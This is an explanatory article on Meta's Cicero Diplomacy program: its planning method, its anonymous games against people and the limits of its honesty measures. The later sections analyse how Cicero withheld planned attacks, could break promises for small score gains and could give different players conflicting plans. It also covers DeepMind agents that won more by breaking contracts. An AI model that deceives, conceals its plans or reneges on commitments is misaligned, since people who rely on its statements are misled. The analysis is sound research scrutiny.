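It is hard to tell how much the intents and filters contributed to Cicero's scores. Brown and colleagues ran simulated games in which one version of Cicero faced six agents that imitated human orders and messages. The regular version scored 32.0%. It scored 35.8% without the nonsense filters and 35.5% with neither intents nor filters, with standard errors of just under 2 points. A version that sent about four times as many messages scored 50.4%.

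The likely reason is that in human games, players who exchange many friendly messages also tend to make friendly moves toward each other. The imitating agents reproduced this pattern and became more cooperative the more messages they received, whatever the messages said. Removing the filters let more messages through. Against six copies of Cicero, which also relied on planning, leaving out intents and filters made no measurable difference. Brown and colleagues report no such comparison against people, so the expert ratings are still the main evidence for intents.

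### Predicting players who negotiate in private

Diplodocus ran piKL for all seven players at once. That works when everyone has the same information, but conversations in Diplomacy are private. Suppose Cicero, playing Italy, tells Austria that it will move to Venice. If the planner treated this as common knowledge, it would predict that France adjusts its orders in response to a message it never saw.

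Cicero therefore runs piKL separately with each rival. The anchor policy for each pair draws on the conversation between the two, along with the board and recent orders. The planner considers 35 possible sets of orders for each player. To choose them, it first samples 30 from the anchor policy. A faster network, trained by self-play and without access to conversations, contributes strong moves that people tend to overlook. This network proposes up to 1,024 more sets, and the planner adds the 30 that the network rates most likely. The planner then keeps the 35 of these 60 that the anchor policy rates highest.

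Each pair goes through 256 iterations. In each one, Cicero and the rival choose orders from their current piKL policies, and the faster network fills in compatible orders for the other five players. The program simulates the turn, the value function estimates both players' expected scores, and piKL updates the two policies.

As in Diplodocus, each player draws an anchor strength at random. Cicero's six values, between 0.001 and 0.3, are higher, so it allows for players who stay closer to habit and to what they have said. The planner also raises the values when the outcome of the turn is very uncertain, because the researchers had noticed informally that people then seem less sensitive to a given difference in expected score. Like Diplodocus, Cicero uses higher values on the first turn, ten times the usual ones.

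The result is six separate forecasts, which leave out agreements among the rivals. Brown and colleagues give the example of a French army that will move to either the Ruhr or Munich with German support. France and Germany have privately agreed on one, but Cicero doesn't know which. If it forecasts a 70% chance that France moves to Munich and a 60% chance that Germany supports a move there, multiplying the two as if they were independent gives a large probability to mismatched orders, which would waste the German support.

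To correct this, Cicero samples 1,000 combinations of orders from the separate forecasts and gives each combination *a* the weight

*w*(*a*) = *P*(*a*) / [*P*(*a*₁) · *P*(*a*₂) · …].

*P*(*a*) is the probability that the self-play network gives to the whole combination, and the denominator is the product of the probabilities it gives to each player's orders separately. The weight is above 1 for orders that tend to occur together and below 1 for orders that rarely do. Suppose the network gives each matching pair a probability of 48% and each mismatched pair 2%. Each destination then has a probability of 50% for each player, so the weight is 0.48/0.25 = 1.92 for a matching pair and 0.02/0.25 = 0.08 for a mismatched pair.

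| France moves to | Germany supports a move to | Separate forecasts multiplied | Weight | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | Munich | 42% | 1.92 | 75% |
| Ruhr | Ruhr | 12% | 1.92 | 21% |
| Munich | Ruhr | 28% | 0.08 | 2% |
| Ruhr | Munich | 18% | 0.08 | 1% |

The probability of mismatched orders falls from 46% to about 3%. Munich is still the more likely target, as in the separate forecasts, but Cicero now predicts that the attack will have support.

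Finally, Cicero chooses its own orders. It selects the set *a* with the highest value of

*u*(*a*) + 0.003 · log τ(*a*),

where *u*(*a*) is the expected score against the reweighted forecast. The anchor policy τ(*a*) gives the probability that a person in Cicero's position would give these orders after the same conversations. If one option is ten times as likely as another under the anchor, it receives a bonus of 0.003 × log 10, or about 0.7 percentage points of expected score. What Cicero has discussed with other players can therefore decide between options of nearly equal value, but a larger gain outweighs it. The planner settles on a single set of orders, not a random mixture, which helps to keep Cicero's messages consistent with its moves.

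### A value function trained without conversations

All these calculations depend on the value function. The researchers could not train it well on human games alone, because they had only about 100,000 final results, and a game's result is weak evidence of how good any one position in it was. Self-play could generate far more games, but having the agents hold full conversations in each would have taken an enormous amount of computation.

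The training method behind Diplodocus did not need conversations, but it tied each player to human play separately. Given the board position, it treated the players' orders as independent, as if nobody could make private agreements. Its value function was therefore likely to underestimate the danger from neighbors who might work together.

The effects of conversation are still visible in the orders people give. In games with negotiation, when Germany supports a French move to Munich, France is usually making that move. A network that predicts the orders of all seven players together can learn this from the board and the orders alone. Bakhtin and colleagues used such a network as a joint anchor policy in self-play. In their version of piKL, a combination of orders *a* for all seven players has a probability proportional to

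τ(*a*) · exp(Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) / λ).

Here τ(*a*) is the probability of the whole combination in human play, and *Q*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) is player *i*'s expected score from their own orders. Suppose the Ruhr and Munich have the same expected score for France as destinations, and supporting either move has the same expected score for Germany. The exponential factor is then the same for all four combinations, so each matching pair keeps its 48% probability. A separate anchor for each player would give every pair 25%, and the coordination would disappear from the simulated games.

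With 35 options for each of seven players, there are about 64 billion combinations, too many to calculate. The training program instead samples combinations as though the players were independent, reweights them to restore the correlations, and moves the policy network a small step toward the result. It uses orders from this policy to continue the simulated game, and the value network learns to predict the expected scores that follow. As in Diplodocus's training, the anchor policy stays fixed.

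Brown and colleagues compared four value functions in two settings. In the first, one agent played against six imitating agents whose orders came from a joint policy, as though they had made private agreements. In the second, it played among agents that planned independently.

| Source of the value function | Score against six coordinating agents | Score among independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of each player separately | 45% | 17% |
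| Imitation of all players jointly | 46% | 15% |
| Self-play with separate anchors, the earlier method | 47% | 26% |
| Self-play with a joint anchor, used in Cicero | 55% | 22% |

The standard errors are about 1 point. Against coordinating opponents, the earlier method hardly improved on imitation, while the new one gained another 8 points. Among independent agents, the earlier method did better than the new one, because expecting coordination is a mistake when there is none. People who negotiate are presumably more like the coordinating agents. But those agents' orders came from a joint imitation policy, the same kind of policy that anchored Cicero's training, so the comparison may overstate Cicero's advantage against people.

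The new value function also helped the complete program. In the simulated games against six imitating agents that could send messages, Cicero scored 32.0% with the new value function and 25.8% with one learned only from human games.

### When another player gives false information

Brown and colleagues show how easily a false message can mislead a program that only imitates. England's opening has prepared an army to cross to Norway, and the imitation network gives this move a probability of about 94%. Russia, which would much prefer the army to go elsewhere, then thanks England for agreeing to send it to Belgium. England made no such agreement, but the network now gives Belgium a probability of 85%.

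In human games, people usually send such thanks only when there is an agreement, so the network learned to treat them as a sign of one. It cannot distinguish thanks for a real agreement from thanks for a pretended one. Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), gives a similar example, in which a player could get an imitating agent to leave Paris by writing that they were glad it had agreed to leave.

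The planner prevents this by comparing the results of the moves. Suppose that after Russia's message the network gives Norway a probability of only 5%. Belgium is then 17 times as likely, which gives it an advantage of 0.003 × log 17, or 0.85 percentage points, in the formula for Cicero's own orders. If Norway's result is better by more than that, Cicero still goes to Norway.

A network can therefore predict people accurately on average and still be a poor basis for decisions. Noam Brown, one of Cicero's lead researchers, gave Imbue, an AI research company, the example of two models of a human driver. The first is right 99% of the time, but when it is wrong, it predicts that the driver will go off a bridge. The second is right 98% of the time, and when it is wrong, it is wrong only about the turn signal. Brown considered the second the better model of human behavior.

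Cicero uses the same reasoning to decide how far to rely on a promise, rather than classifying messages as true or false during a game. The anchor policy reflects what a player has said, and piKL then adjusts the forecast according to how much that player would gain by doing something else. Bakhtin and colleagues show this in a position where Cicero, as France, is fighting England and has proposed peace.

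- If England agrees to leave the Channel in return for the withdrawal of Cicero's fleet, Cicero predicts with 85% probability that England will retreat to the North Sea. It withdraws its own fleet to the North Atlantic and starts moving its armies away from the coast.
- If England answers that it can't trust Cicero, Cicero puts the chance of an English attack at about 90%. It attacks Edinburgh with the fleet and keeps its armies on the coast.
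- If England agrees only on condition that Cicero's armies leave Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies where they can defend, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

Cicero considers only how a conversation affects the current turn's orders. It does not calculate how keeping or breaking a promise now will affect whether the other player trusts it three years later. The value function includes the typical consequences of negotiation, but it can distinguish a neighbor who has been an ally all game from one Cicero has just betrayed only if the position or recent orders differ. An intent also can't represent a question asked to gain information or a reason for a move. The language model can still produce such messages because it imitates people, who write them, but the planner does not choose them for their strategic effect.

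### How much of the design is specific to Diplomacy

Brown and colleagues list about twenty networks that Cicero runs during a game, including the 16 nonsense classifiers. People decided in advance how Cicero would divide the work, and they made special training data for several of the parts. A few days after the announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and his co-author Ernest Davis called the system "heavily prestructured". They contrasted it with the view that progress comes mainly from making one general model larger.

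Marcus and Davis were impressed by the result but doubted that it would transfer easily. A program like AlphaZero, which learns entirely by self-play, could learn Go on a larger board with little extra human work. A version of Cicero for a different map might need another 125,000 games played by people. This objection applies most clearly to the anchor policies and the language model, which depend on records of human play, and less to piKL, which has also predicted human moves in chess and Go. The method of labeling intents could in principle work wherever there are records of both what people said and what they did next, though the researchers tested it only on Diplomacy.

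Meta said Cicero could play only Diplomacy, but suggested that similar methods could help an assistant teach someone a skill over a long conversation. In the interview with Imbue, Brown emphasized the benefit of using more computation when making a decision, as Cicero's planner does. Brown expected very large gains if someone found a general way to do this with language models, but noted that the methods used in poker and Go were each fairly specific to their game.

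## The forty anonymous games of 2022

Meta tested the finished program on webDiplomacy, in a league for "blitz" games with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Cicero played 40 games between August 19 and October 13, 2022, taking one of the seven seats in each. It faced 82 different people, more than half of whom played it more than once. If no one had won outright by the end of 1908, the game's eighth year, play stopped and sum-of-squares scoring divided the points. Games took just under two hours on average. Cicero sent 5,277 messages, about 132 per game, and received a similar number.

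### Opponents who did not know about the program

webDiplomacy tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes include programs. But Meta did not tell the league's players that any particular game included one, and the site hid usernames during play. Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons for keeping quiet. They wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and they expected that players who knew about it would be biased for or against working with it. In Meta's earlier no-press experiments, a number of players had said that they tried to identify the program in order to attack it. They often failed, but in those games they had only its moves to go on.

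In the league, no message during a game suggested that anyone thought they were playing a program. One player mentioned in a chat after a game that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion did not spread. Cicero made mistakes that might have exposed it, but Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that players overlooked them because they had little time and because people sometimes make similar mistakes.

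After the experiment, Meta told all the participants that they had played with an AI and asked for their consent before publishing their conversations with it. In the news story *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2022), Jonathan Gratch, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who studies negotiating programs, thought that agents able to influence people should come with guardrails, such as telling people that they are interacting with an AI. Such a warning would have changed what the league measured, which was how well Cicero plays among people who think it is human.

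### Scores and rankings

Cicero's average score was 25.8%, about what a player with 8 centers earned in the scoring example at the start. Its opponents' average of 12.4% follows from that score, because the seven scores in a game add up to 100%, which leaves 74.2% for the other six players. Saying that Cicero scored "more than double the average of its opponents" is therefore equivalent to saying that it scored 1.8 times the 14.3% that equal players would average.

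Cicero finished 11.5 points above an equal share, a lead that chance is unlikely to explain. Meta's simulations had a standard error of 1.7 points over 280 games. If scores in the league varied about as much, the standard error over its 40 games would be about 4.5 points.

Its rank depends on which players count. Meta published everyone's average score and number of games, which give the following places.

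| Participants included | Number, with Cicero | Cicero's place | Place as a share of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 83 | 10th | 12% |
| At least two games | 46 | 4th | 9% |
| At least three games | 34 | 3rd | 9% |
| At least five games | 19 | 2nd | 11% |

Meta's "top 10%" refers to the second row, which leaves out the 37 people who played only once. Leaving them out is reasonable, because one game is a poor measure of anyone's skill. Of those 37, thirteen scored nothing and four scored more than 45%. Six of the nine people ranked above Cicero had played only one game.

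The one regular player with a higher average than Cicero scored 35.1% over 11 games. By the same estimate, the standard error for 11 games is between 8 and 9 percentage points, so this person may have been better than Cicero or may have been lucky. The regular player ranked just below Cicero averaged 24.5% over six games.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh wrote in *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* (The Conversation, 2022) that around 10% of Cicero's human opponents had beaten it. Roughly that share had a higher average than Cicero, but far more people must have finished ahead of it in at least one game, since nobody who averages 25.8% comes first every time. When the Reddit user edwardzachary785 asked Meta's researchers how they had found players of different levels, another user who claimed to have taken part replied. This self-described "generally crap player" reported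 doing better than Cicero twice and worse once.

Cicero also came first in an eight-game tournament within the league. This fits with the rest of its record but adds little to it, because the scoring favored participants who played often, and most did not. Each of the 21 participants could play up to six games and was ranked by the average of their best three. A player with results of 50%, 40%, 30% and three zeros would average 20% but score 40%. The eight games had 56 seats, fewer than three per participant, and only six participants played at least five games.

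### What "human-level" can mean here

Meta AI (2022) announced Cicero as the first AI to achieve human-level performance in Diplomacy. The scores clearly support this if "human-level" means better than the average participant. It could also fairly mean as good as the league's better regulars, although only 18 people played five or more games. Those 18 averaged 14.4% per game and everyone else averaged 10.0%, both well below Cicero's score.

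The league provides no evidence about the best players in the world. According to Meta's replies on Reddit, members of the online Diplomacy community designed the league, which included new players as well as people who had done well in other tournaments. Meta also credited "Markus", apparently the co-author Markus Zijlstra, with an important part in organizing the games and balancing the field. The user who had played Cicero three times saw a wide range of skill but nobody whom Diplomacy players would consider at the top of the game. The user added that some people involved in testing and design were "pretty good", and called the format very new and very niche, so few people can have had much practice at it.

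Outside experts were impressed but did not think Cicero had surpassed people. Yoram Bachrach, a computer scientist at DeepMind who had worked on Diplomacy, called the results "spectacular". Marcus and Davis, in Communications of the ACM, judged that Cicero was not yet near world-champion level. Walsh made the same point by comparing Diplomacy with Go, where even the human world champion would now lose every game to the best program.

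### Planning and talking

Cicero's score could reflect good moves, good messages or both. Gratch, quoted by the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, called the work "impressive" but questioned how much the dialogue had contributed, as opposed to the planning. Experts had rated about 10% of Cicero's messages as inconsistent with its plan or the board, which Gratch took as a sign that "it's saying a lot of crap". The experts rated messages before filtering, so the league's players should have seen fewer such errors.

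At its best, Cicero could use the position on the board to persuade other players. Bakhtin and colleagues reproduce part of a test game in which Cicero, as France, and one of the paper's authors, as Turkey, both wanted Tunis. When Turkey refused to give it up, Cicero answered that Turkey could take Serbia and Rome instead. Turkey called these impossible targets, but gave way after Cicero named the fleet moves that would lead to Rome. The researchers chose this exchange as an example of success, so it doesn't show how often such arguments worked in the league.

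Meta's simulated games, in which one agent faced six of another kind, help to separate the effects of planning and talking. Meta ran 280 games for each pairing, 40 with the single agent playing each of the seven powers. The six opponents were either copies of Cicero or imitation agents, which do not plan. Running six copies of Cicero takes a lot of computation, so Meta tested fewer agents against them.

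| Single agent | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero with a value function learned only from human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Cicero sending no messages | 13.7% | not tested |
| Cicero neither sending messages nor using them in planning | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Imitation agent sending no messages | 1.1% | not tested |

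The standard errors are below 2 points. Cicero needed both planning and messages to do well against imitation agents. Without messages, it scored slightly less than an equal share, and Diplodocus-High, which had done well against people in no-press games, scored 11.3%. An imitation agent that sent no messages scored almost nothing.

Planning mattered much more than talking when a single player faced six Ciceros. The player's score fell by about 4 points when it ignored all conversation, 6 when it used the weaker value function, and 10 when it relied on imitation without planning. Opponents who calculate what a move will earn them are harder to win over with messages.

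People presumably fall somewhere between these two kinds of opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the games against imitation agents may not test dialogue reliably, because scores depended almost entirely on the number of messages sent. In the earlier comparison of intents and filters, removing intents did not hurt Cicero's score because these agents responded to frequent messages regardless of their content.

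Sending about four times as many messages raised Cicero's score to 50.4% and an imitation agent's score from 14.3% to 23.6%. Against six Ciceros, the extra messages made no measurable difference to either agent's score.

Cicero used the higher message rate in the league and scored 25.8%, about half its score with the same setting against imitation agents. People were therefore much harder to persuade or outplay than programs trained to copy them, and the 18 points that Cicero lost by keeping silent probably overstate how much its messages helped in the league. Nobody has tested a silent Cicero against people in games where everyone else could talk.

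Answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, Meta's researchers nevertheless called control of the language model through intents "critical to this research". They based this on the experts' ratings of message quality, not on scores.

### Did Cicero's messages improve its cooperation?

The league games provide some direct evidence about cooperation with people. After the first two years of a game, Cicero's plan at the start of a turn included mutual help or a joint attack with at least one other player 65.5% of the time. Such plans work only if both sides give matching orders.

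Meta counted how often Cicero's orders were coordinated with those of other players. For the same positions, the researchers also calculated the orders Cicero would have given before the turn's conversations, and the orders of Diplodocus-High, which ignores messages. They compared all three sets with the orders the other players actually gave. A support for another player's move is coordinated if that player makes the move. A support is effective, as in the DipNet comparison, if it changed the result. The table gives averages per game.

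| Source of the orders | Supports given to other players | Effective supports, given or received | Coordinated supports of moves, given or received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero, final orders | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Cicero, before the turn's conversations | 5.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Diplodocus-High | 7.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Human players in the same games | 6.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

Talking increased Cicero's coordinated supports by a quarter and its effective supports by a third. Diplodocus-High would have offered more help than Cicero, but less of it would have matched what the other players were doing. This is good evidence that Cicero's conversations affected play.

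People still had about 35% more coordinated supports than Cicero. These counts don't support the statement in Meta's announcement that players "often favored working with CICERO over other human participants", but they leave out other kinds of cooperation. A neighbor who keeps a promise not to attack gives no support order, and an alliance from an earlier turn already influences the orders Cicero would give before new conversations begin.

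Cicero scored about twice as much as its opponents while coordinating with others less than they did. The most likely explanation is that most of its advantage came from choosing better moves, as Gratch suspected, and that its messages were good enough to keep other players working with it. Diplodocus-High's results in the no-press tournament also suggest this. It averaged 27% without any messages, close to Cicero's 25.8%, although the opponents and game lengths were different.

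### How the format helped

A human player had five minutes to negotiate with six rivals, an average of 50 seconds for each, including the time to read messages and plan moves. Cicero ran a separate process for each conversation and could answer most messages within 15 to 30 seconds. Marcus and Davis argued that the short turns favored the computer, and that people might still dominate in longer games with more negotiation.

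Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has played a lot of Diplomacy online, made a more detailed case in *On the Diplomacy AI* (2022). People usually write at length to those they want as allies and hardly at all to those they are about to attack, so a sudden silence is a warning. Cicero kept writing to its victims, and it could give all six rivals detailed answers throughout the game. Mowshowitz considered this willingness to talk the core skill of online play, and thought it gave a program an obvious advantage over a person with limited time.

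Anonymity also helped Cicero. A player considering an attack on a neighbor has to think about how the neighbor will react, and some people will spend the rest of the game on revenge. Mowshowitz thought Cicero seldom retaliated, which left its units free for more useful moves. Its opponents could not know this, so they had the same reasons to be careful with Cicero as with a person. Because usernames were hidden, players also could not carry a grudge or a lesson about Cicero's habits from one game to the next.

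These arguments rest largely on a video of one game in which a person knowingly played Russia against six copies of Cicero. After a poor start, the player began asking what a bot would do and took advantage of how little earlier attacks mattered later. Russia's position then improved. One game is weak evidence, but it shows how knowing the opponent could make a difference. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes later games in which people knew that a program might be among the players.

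The fixed end in 1908 had a less certain effect. Mowshowitz thought that Cicero took it into account, while many people noticed too late that long-term alliances were about to lose their value. A reader of the post objected that in the same video several copies of Cicero missed chances to capture centers on the last turn, when they had no reason left to hold back. The short games also made it matter less that Cicero could not plan for how a betrayal would affect relations years later.

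Another reader suspected that Meta chose blitz games mainly because the language model could not keep up a coherent conversation for longer. This is plausible, because the model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. These had to cover the board, recent orders, Cicero's plan and its messages with the six other players, so older messages dropped out. Bakhtin and colleagues describe longer negotiation periods as a harder challenge for future work, because players then discuss their plans in more detail. Mowshowitz did not expect Cicero to do well at a world championship with full-length turns, but he would not have been shocked if further work had changed that.

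## What Cicero's honesty measures covered

Cicero's opponents had to decide whether to believe its messages without seeing its plans. Meta's researchers built several parts of the program to keep those messages consistent with the plans, and they publicly described Cicero as honest.

### What Meta claimed

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they used the planner to make Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", in a game where dishonesty is common. They acknowledge that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Mike Lewis, one of the lead authors, described it differently on Twitter in November 2022, writing that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind", as quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*.

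Meta's researchers gave a similar account on Reddit two weeks later, writing as MetaAI_Official. They said that Cicero might not follow through on something it had discussed, because it might later choose different moves, but that it "does not intentionally lie" to mislead opponents. They added that the best human players seldom lie either, since lying destroys trust.

The claim that Cicero was "largely honest" describes the messages it sent, so anyone with the game records can check it. Lewis's statement describes Cicero's design, so broken promises would not refute it if Cicero was planning to keep each one when it wrote the message. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) set a stricter test, which requires a speaker to make a commitment honestly and then uphold it. Most of Meta's measures addressed only whether a message was honest about the current turn's orders when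 Cicero wrote it. Whether Cicero upheld a commitment depended on how it chose its final orders.

### Matching messages to the plan

The most important measure is that the language model writes its messages based on the intent, the orders that Cicero currently plans to give. Bakhtin and colleagues say this choice "maximizes Cicero's honesty". The same mechanism could have produced lies. If Cicero planned to attack Munich, the program could have given the language model peaceful orders instead, and the model would have written Germany a convincing reassurance, but the researchers did not give the planner this option.

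Intents keep messages honest only if the language model has learned to write messages that match them, and lies in the human games make that harder to learn. For example, a German player might promise to support France into Belgium and then attack Burgundy. If the promise were labeled with the attack, the language model would learn to offer support when the intent is an attack. The network that supplied the labels therefore had to label the message with the promised support.

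To train that network mainly on sincere examples, the researchers removed the 5% of turns most likely to lead to a complaint about lying. Brown and colleagues define a turn's lie score as follows:

*L* is the maximum, over all pairs of players *i* and *j*, of Σₘ *P*(*i* sends *m* to *j* at the start of the next turn).

Each *m* is a possible complaint, so the score measures how likely a complaint is between the two players most likely to have one.

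The researchers removed the high-scoring turns only from the training data of the labeling network. The language model still learned from the lies, but where the labels were right, it learned them as sincere statements of a different plan. This approach uses every message, but the score depends on complaints, so it can miss a lie that the victim did not notice or would not have mentioned.

People rarely tell their victims about a planned attack, so the language model had seen few honest messages about one. Bakhtin and colleagues report that hostile plans sometimes fell outside what the model had learned to handle. Cicero's messages were therefore probably least reliable when it was about to attack the recipient.

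### A filter for contradictions

The researchers also added a filter to reject messages that contradict Cicero's plan. It uses a network that predicts a player's orders from the board and the conversation. The network estimates the probability of Cicero's planned orders with and without the new message. If Cicero plans to attack Munich and the message promises to leave Munich alone, the promise lowers the estimated probability of the attack, and the filter rejects the message.

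The test set contained 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of Cicero had played against people. Experts had marked 20 of them as contradicting their intents. The filter rejected 65% of these and 24% of the others.

| | Messages that contradicted the plan | Other messages |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 13 | about 240 |
| Passed | 7 | about 755 |

The filter reduced contradictions from 2.0% of all messages to about 0.9% of those that passed. The test included only 20 contradictions, so the share the filter catches could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. The researchers had also chosen the filter's threshold using the same messages. In the league games, the filter rejected 19% of candidate messages. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed five games between copies of Cicero found that most rejected messages were not clear contradictions, but thought the filter improved the dialogue.

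The filter may also have failed to catch messages about surprise attacks. It rejects a message if the plan's estimated probability falls by more than 0.005, which appears to mean half a percentage point. If so, it could never reject a message about a plan that started below half a percent, because the estimate could not fall that far. The estimate covers a complete set of orders for all of a player's units, so low values are common, and a sudden attack on a longtime ally may well have one.

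### Keeping quiet about attacks

Honesty about current plans can be costly, since a player who announces an attack gives the victim time to defend. Brown and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, in which a player who truthfully announces the next sign will lose. They built a filter to remove messages that gave away too much. It works in four steps:

1. The language model writes eight candidate messages.
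2. For each one, the planner predicts what the recipient would do after reading it.
3. The program calculates Cicero's expected score if it carries out its planned orders against that prediction.
4. If the best and worst candidates differ by at least 0.7 percentage points, or by a factor of at least 1.1, the program discards the three lowest and picks at random from the rest.

Suppose Cicero, playing Germany, plans to take Denmark from England. If Cicero sends a message admitting this, the planner predicts that England will defend, and Cicero's expected score is 15.0%. If it sends a message about Russia instead, England is less likely to defend, and the expected score is 16.2%. The filter applies because the scores differ by 1.2 percentage points, and it will discard the admission if that message is among the three with the lowest scores.

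The researchers set the limits so that the filter would apply in about 15% of cases. When experts compared a discarded message with a selected one and had a preference, they chose the selected message 62% of the time.

The calculation does not account for whether a message is true. A false statement that led England to move its fleet away would score highly, and only the intent and the contradiction filter would work against it. However, the program only discards the worst candidates and does not search for the best one, and the language model writes all eight from the real plan. This probably means that Cicero often fails to mention an attack and less often denies one.

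Andrew Goff, the Diplomacy champion who worked with Meta's team, gave a similar description of Cicero's behavior in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie*. He said Cicero did not volunteer information without a purpose but usually answered specific questions honestly. Goff thought Cicero had learned this discretion on its own, but a filter that the researchers designed for the purpose must explain part of it. He also said that announcing attacks did not hurt Cicero's results, because a victim can't tell whether to believe the announcement. If he is right, the filter did little to improve those results.

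Goff told Vice that Cicero "performs better when it doesn't lie". Meta published no comparison with a version designed to lie. The closest comparison it made was with a version without intents or filters, whose language model imitated people, including their lies. That version did no worse than the regular Cicero in simulated games, though those games were a poor test of the content of messages.

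### Honest messages and changing plans

A message that matches Cicero's plan when Cicero writes it can still turn out to be false, because Cicero recalculates its plan during negotiation. Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game. Over the 16 negotiation turns of a full game, that is about 18 messages per turn, and Cicero might revise its plan as many times. New information from another player can change the plan. The plan can also change without new information, because the planner samples possible orders at random and two calculations from the same information can favor different moves.

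Suppose Cicero, playing Austria, plans to keep its army in Trieste and tells Italy so early in a turn. Russia then proposes a joint attack, and the planner selects an order to move the army instead. Italy is now relying on a false statement. A person who had changed plans in good faith might tell Italy, but nothing in Cicero's design prompts it to do so. The network that determines whether Cicero writes to a player takes the conversation and the board as input, but not Cicero's intent. An added rule makes Cicero contact a player because of its plan, but only when the plan is to cooperate. If Cicero does write to Italy again, the filter against giving away plans may discard a message that mentions the change.

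Cicero ran its six conversations as separate processes, which added another source of false statements. Brown and colleagues write that the processes operated "wholly independently", so Cicero could tell Italy about one plan and Russia about another at the same time. Each message would match the plan in the process that wrote it, but Cicero could carry out only one of the plans.

Intents also left out agreements with third parties. An intent contained orders only for Cicero and the message's recipient, so the intent for a message to England did not include a German move, even one Cicero had just arranged. The researchers considered including other players' orders but decided against it, partly because such intents are harder to label in human messages and harder for the planner to select.

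Cicero's promises about later turns were based on even less planning, because the planner calculates only the current turn. The later orders in an intent are just a prediction of what people would discuss, and they go no further than the next round of movement.

One of the paper's examples of successful cooperation shows the consequence. Cicero, as Austria, recommends a "Lepanto", an Italian attack on Turkey by sea. Italy agrees but says it will need help in 1902, and Cicero answers, "Of course, happy to do that!" When it wrote this, Cicero had not calculated whether helping Italy in 1902 would be a good move. It had no plan to keep the promise, though it was not lying in the sense of hiding a contrary plan.

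### What it cost Cicero to break a promise

At the end of the turn, Cicero submits the orders *a* with the highest value of

*u*(*a*) + 0.003 · log τ(*a*).

As before, *u* is the expected score and τ is the anchor policy's probability. A promise usually makes the promised orders more likely under the anchor. Cicero therefore prefers a stab to the promised move only if

*u*(stab) − *u*(promised move) > 0.003 · log[τ(promised move) / τ(stab)].

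Suppose the conversation makes the promised move 60% likely and the stab 3% likely. The ratio is 20 and its natural logarithm is about 3.0, so the stab has to gain at least 0.9 percentage points of expected score. The required gain rises slowly as the stab becomes less likely.

| Probability of the promised move | Probability of the stab | Gain needed for the stab |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 0.2 points |
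| 60% | 3% | 0.9 points |
| 60% | 0.3% | 1.6 points |
| 60% | 0.03% | 2.3 points |

These are small amounts compared with the value of a supply center. In the scoring example at the start, five players held 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centers. If the player with 8 took one from the player with 6 on the last turn, their share would rise by 6 percentage points, from 25.6% to 31.6%. For the rule to prevent this, the anchor policy would have to rate the promised move more than 500 million times as likely as the stab. Cicero would be unlikely to consider such improbable orders anyway, since the planner keeps only the 35 sets of orders that the anchor policy rates highest. Earlier in a game, the expected gain from taking a center is usually smaller because neighbors have time to respond.

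Bakhtin and colleagues deliberately kept Cicero's own anchor strength low so that it could depart from the likely human move when that move was poor, while conversations had a stronger influence on its forecasts of other players. Of the six anchor strengths it uses for those players, five are above 0.003 before any adjustment for uncertainty. At 0.03, for example, the stab in the 60% and 3% case would have to gain 9 points to become as likely as the promised move. Cicero could therefore break its word for a smaller gain than its forecasts assumed most other players would need.

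The rule penalizes an unusual move by the same amount whether or not it breaks an agreement. The strength of the penalty also depends on how people behaved in the recorded games. Brown and colleagues mention removing likely lies from the labeling network's training data but don't mention doing so for the anchor policy, and a network that predicts people has to learn how often they lie. If players in similar positions often broke such promises, the anchor policy might give the promised move a probability of 45% and the stab 40%, and a gain of 0.04 points would then be enough to favor the stab.

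A promise can even make a stab more attractive. If England believes that Cicero will stay out of the Channel, it may reply that its fleet is leaving for the North Sea. The anchor policy takes this reply into account, so the planner expects the Channel to be open and assigns a higher value to moving in. Cicero can make the promise sincerely, with no plan to break it, then recalculate after England's reply and find that breaking it now brings more than 0.9 points.

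### When breaking agreements pays

DeepMind published a study of this problem two weeks after Meta's announcement. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, gave no-press agents a way to make formal agreements, without any natural language. The agents had first learned from human games and then improved through self-play. An agreement, or contract, limits the orders that two players may give in the coming turn. The researchers tested two kinds:

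- In a peace contract, neither side may move into the other's provinces or supply centers, or help anyone else to do so.
- In a full contract, the two sides agree on exact orders for all their units. Each player can accept only one of these per turn.

The agents simulate the next turn to estimate what a contract would be worth. For full contracts, they look for the one that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. This is a standard solution from bargaining theory, and it favors balanced offers. When contracts were binding, agents that negotiated full contracts won up to 2.5 times as often as silent agents, and agents that negotiated peace contracts won up to 56% more often than silent agents.

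Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. A "Conditional Deviator" signs contracts like the other agents, then looks for its best orders, assuming that its partner will keep the agreement. It breaks the contract if those orders violate it and are worth more than any that respect it. In games against honest negotiators, Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often.

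Breaking a contract helped the deviator for two reasons. It knew its partner's orders almost for certain from the signed contract, so it could choose the best reply to them. The honest agents also kept signing contracts with it afterward, so it faced no later penalty.

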